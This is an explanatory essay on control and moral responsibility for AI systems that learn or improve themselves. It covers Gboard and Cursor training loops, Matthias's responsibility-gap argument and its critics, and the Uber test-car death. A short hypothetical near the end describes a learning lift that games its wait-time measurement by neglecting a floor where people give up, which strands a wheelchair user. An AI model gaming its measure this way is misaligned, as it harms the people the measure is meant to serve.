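# Responsibility and control in systems that combine people with self-improving AI

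## What it means to control a system that changes itself

Many artificial intelligence systems keep changing after people start using them. Phone keyboards learn new words, code editors adjust to the suggestions that programmers accept, and some AI laboratories use their current models to help build the next ones. People take part throughout, as users, trainers or supervisors. People and an AI system form a composite human-AI system when they jointly produce an outcome that neither would produce alone. When the AI part of such a system changes, it matters who controls the change and who answers for any harm that follows. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have written about this, and some of their disagreement comes from mixing up different senses of "loop", "control" and "responsibility".

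### Three loops in a phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word as a person types, and the person taps the suggestion or ignores it. This is a decision loop, in which an AI system proposes or takes an action and a person may approve, correct or stop it.

Gboard also changes through a slower cycle. In 2017, Google's researchers explained how the app improved its suggestions for web searches (VentureBeat, *Following Apple, Google tests differential privacy in Gboard for Android*, 2017). The phone stores the context and whether the person clicked, then works out on the device how the model should change. Google calls this federated learning. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, the phone does this work only while it is charging, idle and on Wi-Fi, and a server combines the adjustments from many phones. *Advances in private training for production on-device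 language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that each round of training for Brazilian Portuguese drew on more than 12,000 phones. There were 2,000 rounds in 14 days, and no phone took part in more than two. Google then tries the new model on users and decides whether to launch it. This is a learning loop, in which results or people's reactions change the AI and so change how it acts.

Google also uses AI models to train other AI models. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how engineers prompt large language models to pick out public text on topics that people might discuss on their phones, rewrite articles as chats, and invent new chats. Small keyboard models train on this artificial text before they train on anyone's typing. At that early stage, they predicted the next word 22.8% more accurately, in relative terms, than models that had started from ordinary web text.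 Small models that have learned from real typing also help score the artificial text, and the more lifelike examples then count for more in training the large model that proofreads messages. A development loop is a cycle in which AI systems help build, test and train their successors. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has a modest one, since people write the prompts and choose what to launch.

A person can accept or reject each of a system's suggestions and still have no say in how the system learns from those choices. The code editor Cursor is an example. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or rejects. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company uses those choices for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its average reward. In their simplified version, the reward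 is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The training therefore favours showing a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds one in four.

If the company had chosen 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the threshold would be one in two, and programmers who judged suggestions exactly as before would see fewer of them. Programmers' choices have a great deal of influence in aggregate, since the model handles over 400 million requests a day, but the company decides how much each choice counts. The company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Many small updates of this kind can add up to a large change that nobody chose as a whole, a process called drift.

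"Human in the loop" usually means that a person's approval or intervention is part of how a system works, but what the person controls depends on which loop is meant. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies the phrase to the process of improvement itself. In the paper, a human is *in* the loop if a person reviews each change, and *on* the loop if an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results and control release. The loop is *closed* if the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review. By these definitions, even a Cursor user who rejects every bad suggestion is a source of data for the model's training and is neither in nor on that loop.

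### Four degrees of change

"Self-improving" covers systems that differ a great deal in who does the changing. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- A fixed system stays as its developer installed it until someone installs something else.
- A retrained system changes because its developer collects data from use, trains a new version and releases it. Gboard and Cursor Tab both belong here, however automatic the process looks from outside.
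- A self-updating system alters its own weights, stored instructions or code while in operation, and those alterations determine how it behaves later. This is self-modification.
- A successor-building system helps to design, train or test the system that will replace it.

The borders between categories are not sharp, and whether a system counts as *fixed* depends especially on which part of it one examines. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* borrows a distinction from control theory: in an open-loop system the outputs do not affect later inputs, while in a closed-loop system they do. A language model whose weights never change looks open-loop, but if it keeps notes, they can change how it behaves later. Connecting two open-loop systems can also create a closed loop. One reader of the essay objected that feeding outputs back in is not enough, because a closed loop in the useful sense also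 feeds back an *evaluation* of how well the output served some goal. That seems right, and it makes the test practical, since one can look for the place where something scores the results and the score alters later behaviour.

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI improving AI, with each improved version helping to make the next. Surveys differ on what counts as self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require plain self-improvement to be autonomous, with no continuing human annotation or correction, and continuous, with each round building on the last. Other models, such as automatic checkers, may still help. Cursor Tab probably does not meet this definition, since its training depends on a constant supply of human reactions.

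Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, set a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. They illustrate it with three versions of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits software. The first detects that it keeps submitting untested code and adds an instruction to itself to run tests first, which changes how it does its task. The second rewrites the rule that selects examples for its future training, which changes how it learns. The third revises the procedure by which it rewrites such rules and keeps using the revised procedure in later rounds. Only the third meets their definition, because it improves its own improvement process. Chen and colleagues instead call improvement bounded if a fixed, outside standard measures it, and open-ended if the system can also change the standard or the improvement process.

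### What changes, and who can see it

A modern AI system has roughly three kinds of parts that can change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Memory and written instructions are text that the system stores and reads back. Code is the software around the model, which controls when the model is called, what tools it may use and when it must stop. Chen and colleagues call everything around the model the *harness*, and by their definition, both outsiders and the agent can inspect and edit it.

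When a system changes its instructions or code, a reviewer can read what changed, though a long code change may take days to understand. When it changes its weights, comparing the versions yields a list of numbers that moved slightly, often millions or billions of them, with no written statement of the new rule. Reviewers mostly have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which shows them only how behavior changed on the inputs they thought to try. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor presume that their model internally estimates whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, but they write that "we leave that up to the optimizer", meaning the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

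Developers sometimes hide part of the change on purpose to protect privacy. On a help page for its Messages app, Google describes Secure Aggregation, a method that combines adjustments from many phones so that the company cannot inspect those from any one phone. Google also uses it for some of Gboard's models. The method protects what people type, but it also prevents the company from tracing an odd new suggestion back through the adjustments to the phone it came from.

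### Five powers over the loop

"Control" of a changing system is best treated as a bundle of five powers, since a party can hold one and lack the rest.

| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it over Gboard |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Decide what counts as an improvement | Google |
| Choose the feedback | Decide which events count, and for how much | Google; typists only supply the events |
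| See what changed | Compare the new version with the old | Google, for the combined result |
| Approve the change | Decide whether the new version goes into use | Google |
| Stop or reverse it | Halt the learning or restore an earlier version | Google; a typist can withdraw one phone |

The typist has limited control over the system. Federated learning is on by default, and the typist can turn it off at any time, but this only stops their own phone from contributing. Other phones still contribute, and Google continues to launch new models.

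Gboard is a simple case because one company holds nearly all the powers. Elsewhere they are divided among the developer who builds a system, the deployer who puts it to use, the operator who runs it from day to day, and sometimes a regulator. The powers also depend on one another. Someone who must approve an update but cannot see what it changed can approve it only as a formality. Someone who can see a bad change but cannot reverse it can at best warn others. Pu and colleagues define human control as having practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system. The word "practical" matters because a right to reverse an update gives little control if nobody kept the earlier version.

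### Five things "responsible" can mean

An imaginary accident helps distinguish the senses of responsibility. A nurse starts typing a drug's name in a message to a colleague, and the keyboard suggests the name of a different drug. The nurse taps the suggestion without looking, and the colleague gives a patient the wrong drug.

The nurse, the colleague, the keyboard and its engineers all helped cause the harm, as perhaps did thousands of strangers whose typing had made the wrong name the likelier completion. But causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, a young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent anyone should blame, and an adult can be blameless for flipping a switch that sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

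Assigned duty comes with a role or a task. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* gives the example of telling someone it is their responsibility to analyse certain blood samples. The nurse had a duty to check the drug's name, and would have had it even if no harm had followed. Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether it is fair to blame or praise someone for what happened.

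Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face its consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* defines it as answerability and names three things that make it possible: recognition of an authority, questioning, and limits on power. The hospital's director may have to answer to the patient's family for a mistake the director did not make. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can apply with or without fault. The hospital might have to pay even if every person involved had behaved reasonably.

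### Control, knowledge and blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces to Aristotle. Under the control condition, the action must have originated in the person, and the person must have had enough control over it. Under the knowledge condition, the person must have known what they were doing. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems can meet neither condition because they lack free will and awareness, so responsibility has to rest with people.

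Under the knowledge condition, the reason for a person's ignorance matters, because most philosophers hold that blameworthy ignorance does not fully excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch, but he loses much of that excuse if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button.

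Two disputes about John bear on systems that learn. The first is about how specific his foresight must have been. Some philosophers say he must have believed Mary might break an arm, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. A developer who releases a learning system can rarely predict which bad behaviour it will pick up, but can often predict that it may pick up some. That developer has an excuse on the stricter view, but much less of one on the looser view.

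The other dispute is about when ignorance excuses people. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for an earlier act that left them ignorant, such as throwing away the booklet. He argued that blame for the earlier act also requires awareness at that time. Applied to each earlier act in turn, this reasoning could excuse nearly everyone. Opponents point to cases like a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The babysitter wasn't thinking of the danger at that moment, yet blame still seems fair. The babysitter seems like the better model for a company that knew its system learned from users but forgot to check what it was learning.

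Many people usually share control of a system, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

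Unlike the Therac-25, Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed through use. In 2016, it began posting racist and misogynistic comments after interacting with people on Twitter, and Microsoft shut it down. Coeckelbergh discusses an analysis that attributed responsibility mainly to the designers, the developers and those who decided to release the bot, but doubts that the users were much less responsible. Coeckelbergh also stresses the importance of time, since one has to know who did what and when. If a model changes every two hours, an investigator first has to establish which version was running. Without a record, the control and knowledge conditions become very hard to apply to anybody. Such difficulties underlie the claim that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly should answer for a harm but no one can fairly be held responsible.

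Responsibility includes a duty to prevent harm as well as having to answer for harm that has already happened. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with a siege in which a barrister died. Afterwards one can ask what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bore for the death, but they already had a duty to safeguard the lives of the people around them before anyone fired. Such duties suit changing systems fairly well, because nobody has to foresee the particular harm before assigning them. Whoever has the power to approve an update can have the duty to test it, and whoever can reverse an update can have the duty to keep the old version and watch for reasons to restore it.

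## The self-adjusting lift: the argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

The claim that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible goes back to *The responsibility gap*, a short 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. He imagines a tall office building whose lifts use neural networks and reinforcement learning to learn from the traffic and cut waiting times. One lift leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed the parameters of its own program since installation and that nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular wait, and Matthias accepts that reply.

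The lift updates itself, and no engineer reviews its changes. Not all of Matthias's other examples are like this. A Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and later drives into a hole because it relies on those memories. An imagined advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. A program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images gives a false alarm. The cancer program learned from examples before its release, and its designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. The lift is a much better test of the argument, since nothing in the cancer case depends on the machine changing after release. Matthias says of that case, in a footnote, that society has simply chosen to use a risky technology for its benefits.

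### The argument, step by step

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, which have operating manuals that describe what they will do in normal use. The manual lets the operator handle the machine predictably. In his account, this is how control, and responsibility with it, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual can be unwritten. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so people who burn their house down with one are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

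Set out in steps, the argument about learning machines runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control while the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for departures from the manual.
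3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on after leaving the factory, and its surroundings shape those changes.
4. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or prevent its particular acts.
5. The operator cannot do so either, because people often lack the information or the speed to supervise such a machine.
6. Better engineering will not remove the harmful acts, because a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors.
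7. So there are harmful acts for which it would be unjust to hold either the manufacturer or the operator responsible.
8. Society will not give up such machines, so it faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias supports his claim that control is being lost with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. The designer of a neural network has to rely on tests, and if the network keeps learning in use, a test result may soon be out of date. The programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms", and part of the control passes to the machine's surroundings.

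The claim about errors rests on the same feature. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, a good system will learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and will have to unlearn this when the conference ends. It learns by trying things, and some of what it tries will be wrong. Matthias concludes that "errors are unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system", whereas engineers had traditionally regarded an error as a fault in the product. Even a proof that the lifts will eventually settle on the best behaviour does not rule out long waits before then.

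### Foreseeing one wait and foreseeing long waits

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had enough control". As with John and the treadmill, much depends on how specific the foresight must be. The manufacturer could not have predicted this executive's wait, but it could easily have known that a lift experimenting with its own schedule would sometimes make someone wait far too long.

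*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on whether AI creates a responsibility gap, makes the point with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash and could not have known that a seizure was coming then. But the driver knew that seizures happen and how they can affect someone driving, and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to users of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. They cannot predict the particular accident, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and users ought to know about them.

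Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives a simpler case. Someone who chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, is responsible for the harm it does, so unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility.

Matthias anticipates part of this, saying that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems wrong, because a manufacturer can use such a statistic to estimate how often people will get stuck, though not who, and that is enough to create a duty to prepare.

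The manufacturer also controls how bad the errors can get. Matthias's lift minimises *overall* waiting time. By that standard, a wait of half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, is worth accepting if it saves 900 other passengers slightly more than two seconds each. If the penalty grew with the square of each wait, the trade would no longer be worthwhile, because cutting 900 waits from 20 seconds to 18 would remove 68,400 penalty points, while the executive's wait alone would add 3,240,000. The manufacturer could also add a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The system would still make errors, as Matthias says, but far smaller ones. A manual could then state the limit even though it could not list the lift's movements, and the operator would regain some of the predictability that a manual is supposed to give.

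What people can foresee also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone today would accept the excuse that he didn't foresee this. It is harder to say whether it was a good excuse at the time, when almost nobody had experience with worms.

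### The decision to put it into service

Someone decided to install the lift, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can be blamed for such decisions. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

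Matthias partly concedes the point in another footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts if it failed to warn of their dangers in the manual. He treats this as a separate matter, partly because there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That defence has some force for systems that explore Mars or screen patients in a region without pathologists. It has much less for an office block, which can run on lifts with fixed rules if people accept somewhat longer waits. Matthias shows that a learning system would perform better in a building with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, but he doesn't show that the building needs one.

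Still, the decision to deploy carries less blame than the epilepsy example suggests. We blame that driver because driving was an unreasonable risk for someone prone to seizures. Careful drivers also know that cars sometimes kill, but we don't ordinarily blame them for accidents that proper care could not have prevented. Nyholm reports Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's related objection that all owners of automated cars impose the same risk, so blaming only those whose cars hit someone punishes them for bad luck. So if the risk was reasonable and everybody took proper precautions, the decision to deploy identifies whom to question but does not make that person blameworthy.

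### Paying without being to blame

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. This can make an argument about blame look like an argument about compensation. It may be unjust to blame a manufacturer that could not have prevented the wait, but it doesn't follow that making it pay would be unjust.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate the victim regardless of what the law requires. He notes that one might reject the assumption that only blameworthy people can justly be made to pay.

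The moral case for rejecting it is fairly strong. Somebody must bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is also a choice. The building's owner gains from shorter waits every day, and the manufacturer profits from selling the system. Either can insure against the occasional disaster and include the cost in the rent or the price, and the manufacturer can redesign the lift if claims become expensive. The passenger can do none of this. These reasons don't depend on anyone having been careless, so Matthias's premise about control does not undermine them. Matthias himself says that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society spreads the cost through taxation and insurance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin likewise propose a tax or compulsory insurance for all users of automated cars.

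Compensation without fault faces objections. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin oppose making carmakers pay, because it might discourage them from developing cars that could bring large benefits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that payment will displace other kinds of responsibility. A rich company can treat damages as a running cost, and liability rules don't cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want somebody punished but there is no suitable person to punish. An insurance payment may not satisfy them. These are good reasons to want more than compensation, but they don't make compensation unjust. Which statutes should require it, and from whom, is a separate question.

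### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism" because he presents the gap as new and intractable. They think he has described one of at least four gaps, and that learning is only one of the causes.

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This is the one that Matthias describes. In their example, an automated car causes an avoidable crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented.
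- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain to one another why something happened. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it failed, the contractors were unable or unwilling to say why.
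- An active responsibility gap exists when people who ought to prevent harm don't recognise that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Soldiers may know the law of war perfectly well and still misuse a new weapon because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

The classification is useful because the gaps need different remedies. A perfect record of the lift's decisions might let the manager explain the long wait to the executive without showing that anyone was to blame. Bureaucracies produced some of these gaps long before machines could learn. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the scheme to teams of people and robot swarms in disaster response, and treats active responsibility as forward-looking and the others as backward-looking. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a further "consent gap", where no identifiable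 consent covers a robot's particular physical action. Learning could plausibly open such a gap, since a patient who agreed to a care robot's behaviour in March has not obviously agreed to what it has learned to do by June.

The active responsibility gap fits awkwardly with the rest, because a manager who ignores a duty to prevent harm *is* responsible and may well be to blame. This problem is serious, and perhaps more common than Matthias's, but it is nearly the reverse of a case in which nobody can fairly be blamed. As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands the system. They add in a footnote that this may not be achievable for systems that can reprogram themselves.

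### People as supervisors

Nyholm questions the idea that a machine acts on its own. He argues that an automated car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals and can take over, stop the car or update it. He compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are doing it together and the parent is in charge. In another version, an adult robs a bank with a child who carries the gun, and the adult is clearly the one responsible.

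On this view the question is *which* people are responsible. To find them, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Two crashes in 2016 show how differently companies can answer. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google admitted "some responsibility" and promised to update the software. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that the customer was always in control and responsible.

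For the lift, the questions point to two parties. The building manager can switch the lift off and will hear the complaints. The manufacturer chose what the lift optimises and understands how it learns. Nyholm admits that it is very difficult to divide responsibility between an owner and a company that monitors and updates the machine, and does not try to settle how to do so.

Nyholm's account works less well where people are supposed to supervise the machine but don't. Matthias argues that nobody can follow sixteen lifts in real time, and a manager who merely could have switched them off is not much like a watchful parent. The manager could still review the week's longest waits every Friday, which would be a slower kind of supervision. But if nobody does even that, calling the arrangement a collaboration adds little to saying that people are using a machine. Nyholm accepts that real gaps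 could appear if people completely lost control of advanced robots. He insists only that such cases should not shape how we judge machines that people can still stop and update.

### Is there a special gap at all?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it calmly, and those that treat it as a cause for worry. Daniel Tigard doubts it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he opposes both the pessimists who would halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because he thinks both are wrong to assume that technology has created one. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) summarises the reasoning behind such doubts, which is that moral institutions are flexible and can adapt to new artefacts. They surely can, but people can also adapt badly, by blaming whoever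 was nearest. The flexibility of our habits therefore does not answer Matthias's question of whether it would be *just* to hold someone responsible.

Königs imagines an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when one arises. He also argues that these gaps would do little damage. The usual worry is that they would make people careless, but he replies that carelessness would itself make people blameworthy.

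This is persuasive as long as we know what taking care means. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people disagree about what counts as a reasonable precaution with an unpredictable machine. If engineers alone set the standard, they may sincerely conclude that nobody is ever at fault. If the system learns in use, we also have to ask how long the duty of care lasts and who holds it after the sale.

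Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs cannot accept gaps and be unbothered by them, since the word "gap" already means that something is missing which ought to be there. Königs anticipated this objection and says that if the definition includes the need for responsibility, his claim becomes that no gaps exist. The dispute is then largely about the word, and the important question is whether people are deprived of something they are owed when a machine causes harm that no one is to blame for.

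Matthias has trouble with this too. He describes an operator on Earth who drives a rover with no learning ability into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is responsible and that society rightly accepts the loss. He never quite explains why the same verdict on a learning rover should threaten "the moral framework of society". The best explanation may be that such cases will become more common, and that people choose to build the machines that produce them. But if people choose to take a risk, somebody can be asked to justify it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar position in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be blamed indirectly for the rest. For them, the real issue is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

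### Answering without fault

A blameless person may still owe the victim something. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists this idea, vicarious responsibility, among several proposed solutions and notes that none has won general agreement on the moral question. Kiener (2022) asked whether people could bridge a responsibility gap at will by taking responsibility. The obvious objection is that saying "I am responsible" cannot make a person responsible who wasn't already.

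Two years later, Kiener replied in *AI and Responsibility*, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and some acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People have it if they caused or helped to cause a harm and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they carried out the duty perfectly. Unlike strict liability, it requires an answer rather than a payment or a penalty, and the answer may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". On this view, taking responsibility builds on answerability that already exists, and lets others hold one person to account without picking that person arbitrarily.

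Kiener's conditions, applied to AI, make far too many people responsible, whereas Matthias found no one responsible. Engineers, testers, regulators, owners and consultants all contributed, and all had duties. It would be impractical to hold all of them to account and unfair to single out a few.

The duty condition does limit who must answer for a lift that learns from its passengers. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The conference guests who kept calling lifts to one floor might well have helped cause a long wait on another. But unlike the manufacturer and the building manager, they had no duty to guard against that, so they do not owe the executive an answer.

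Some philosophers will say that an obligation to explain is not full moral responsibility, and that blame is still missing. Kiener asks what blame would add once people reliably answer for what they did. One reply is that victims often want to know whether an apology expresses guilt or only regret. Another is that a company can learn to apologize as easily as it pays damages. But an inquiry that starts by demanding answers from everyone with a duty is likely to uncover any real fault, and Kiener allows for blame when it does.

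Danaher suggests in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are worth having because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. For example, a machine might decide which of two equally sick patients gets the last hospital bed, so that no doctor has to live with having chosen. The idea is humane, but it covers few cases, and a late lift is not one of them. People may also deceive themselves about who is responsible, since somebody still chose the machine's criteria.

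### What survives for machines that keep learning

Recent writing about AI agents often repeats Matthias's conclusion in a broader form. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But dog owners and lorry drivers also lack complete control, and we still hold them responsible for a good deal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, an agent that keeps operating after its owner has died, or whose controllers hide behind shell companies. Such an agent may have no operator to supervise it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dropping the single idea of a gap and distinguishing epistemic responsibility gaps (roughly, problems of knowledge) from control misalignments (roughly, problems about where control lies).

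Matthias is right about a limited class of cases. Even if a machine's maker tested it well, its owner took a reasonable risk, and both monitored it, the machine may learn harmful behaviour of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Blaming the maker or the owner would then be unjust. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which otherwise rejects his argument, accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences were unforeseeable. Such cases are more likely when a machine keeps learning in use, because it can learn things from new surroundings that no test included.

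A self-adjusting lift might have sensors that count a wait as over when the passenger gives up and takes the stairs. The system might then learn to neglect a floor where people soon give up, because their recorded waits are short. A wheelchair user on that floor would be stranded. In 2004 a manufacturer could perhaps have pleaded surprise. Engineers now know that a system trained to improve a measurement may do so in ways that defeat the measurement's purpose, so a manufacturer today should look for such failures. Even a manufacturer that was honestly surprised loses that excuse once the first complaint reaches it.

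Matthias is also right about testing. If a machine never stops changing, a test before release examines a version that will soon be replaced, so due care must continue after the sale. But he goes too far in treating constant change as unavoidable. Engineers can freeze a copy of the lift's program each night, test it, and release the changes only if it passes, much as Google does with its keyboard models. A company that lets a machine rewrite its own behaviour without such a check has given up the power to approve changes, and it can be asked to justify that decision even if nobody could have predicted the executive's half-hour wait.

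## The Uber test-car death: can the human in the loop carry the blame?

On 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike Matthias's lift, which nobody was watching when it stranded the executive, the car had a paid supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. She was plainly a human in the loop, and prosecutors charged only her.

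The car did not retrain itself. It ran the same version of Uber's software as the company's other test Volvos, and Uber's engineers used recordings from test drives to develop later versions. Vasquez contributed to that slower process, because Uber wanted its drivers to note odd behaviour on a tablet, but the engineers decided what to change. The crash therefore shows how much one can expect of a supervisor when the machine stays the same, which is easier than supervising a machine that changes.

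### What the car detected and what the driver was doing

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
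|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives itself in the right-hand lane | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches her label between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
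| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in its path and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car's software detected an object more than five seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict its path. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier positions. It then treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and its designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

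The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when a situation required braking at more than 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. After the wait, the car would brake hard if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

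An attentive driver would probably have done better. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

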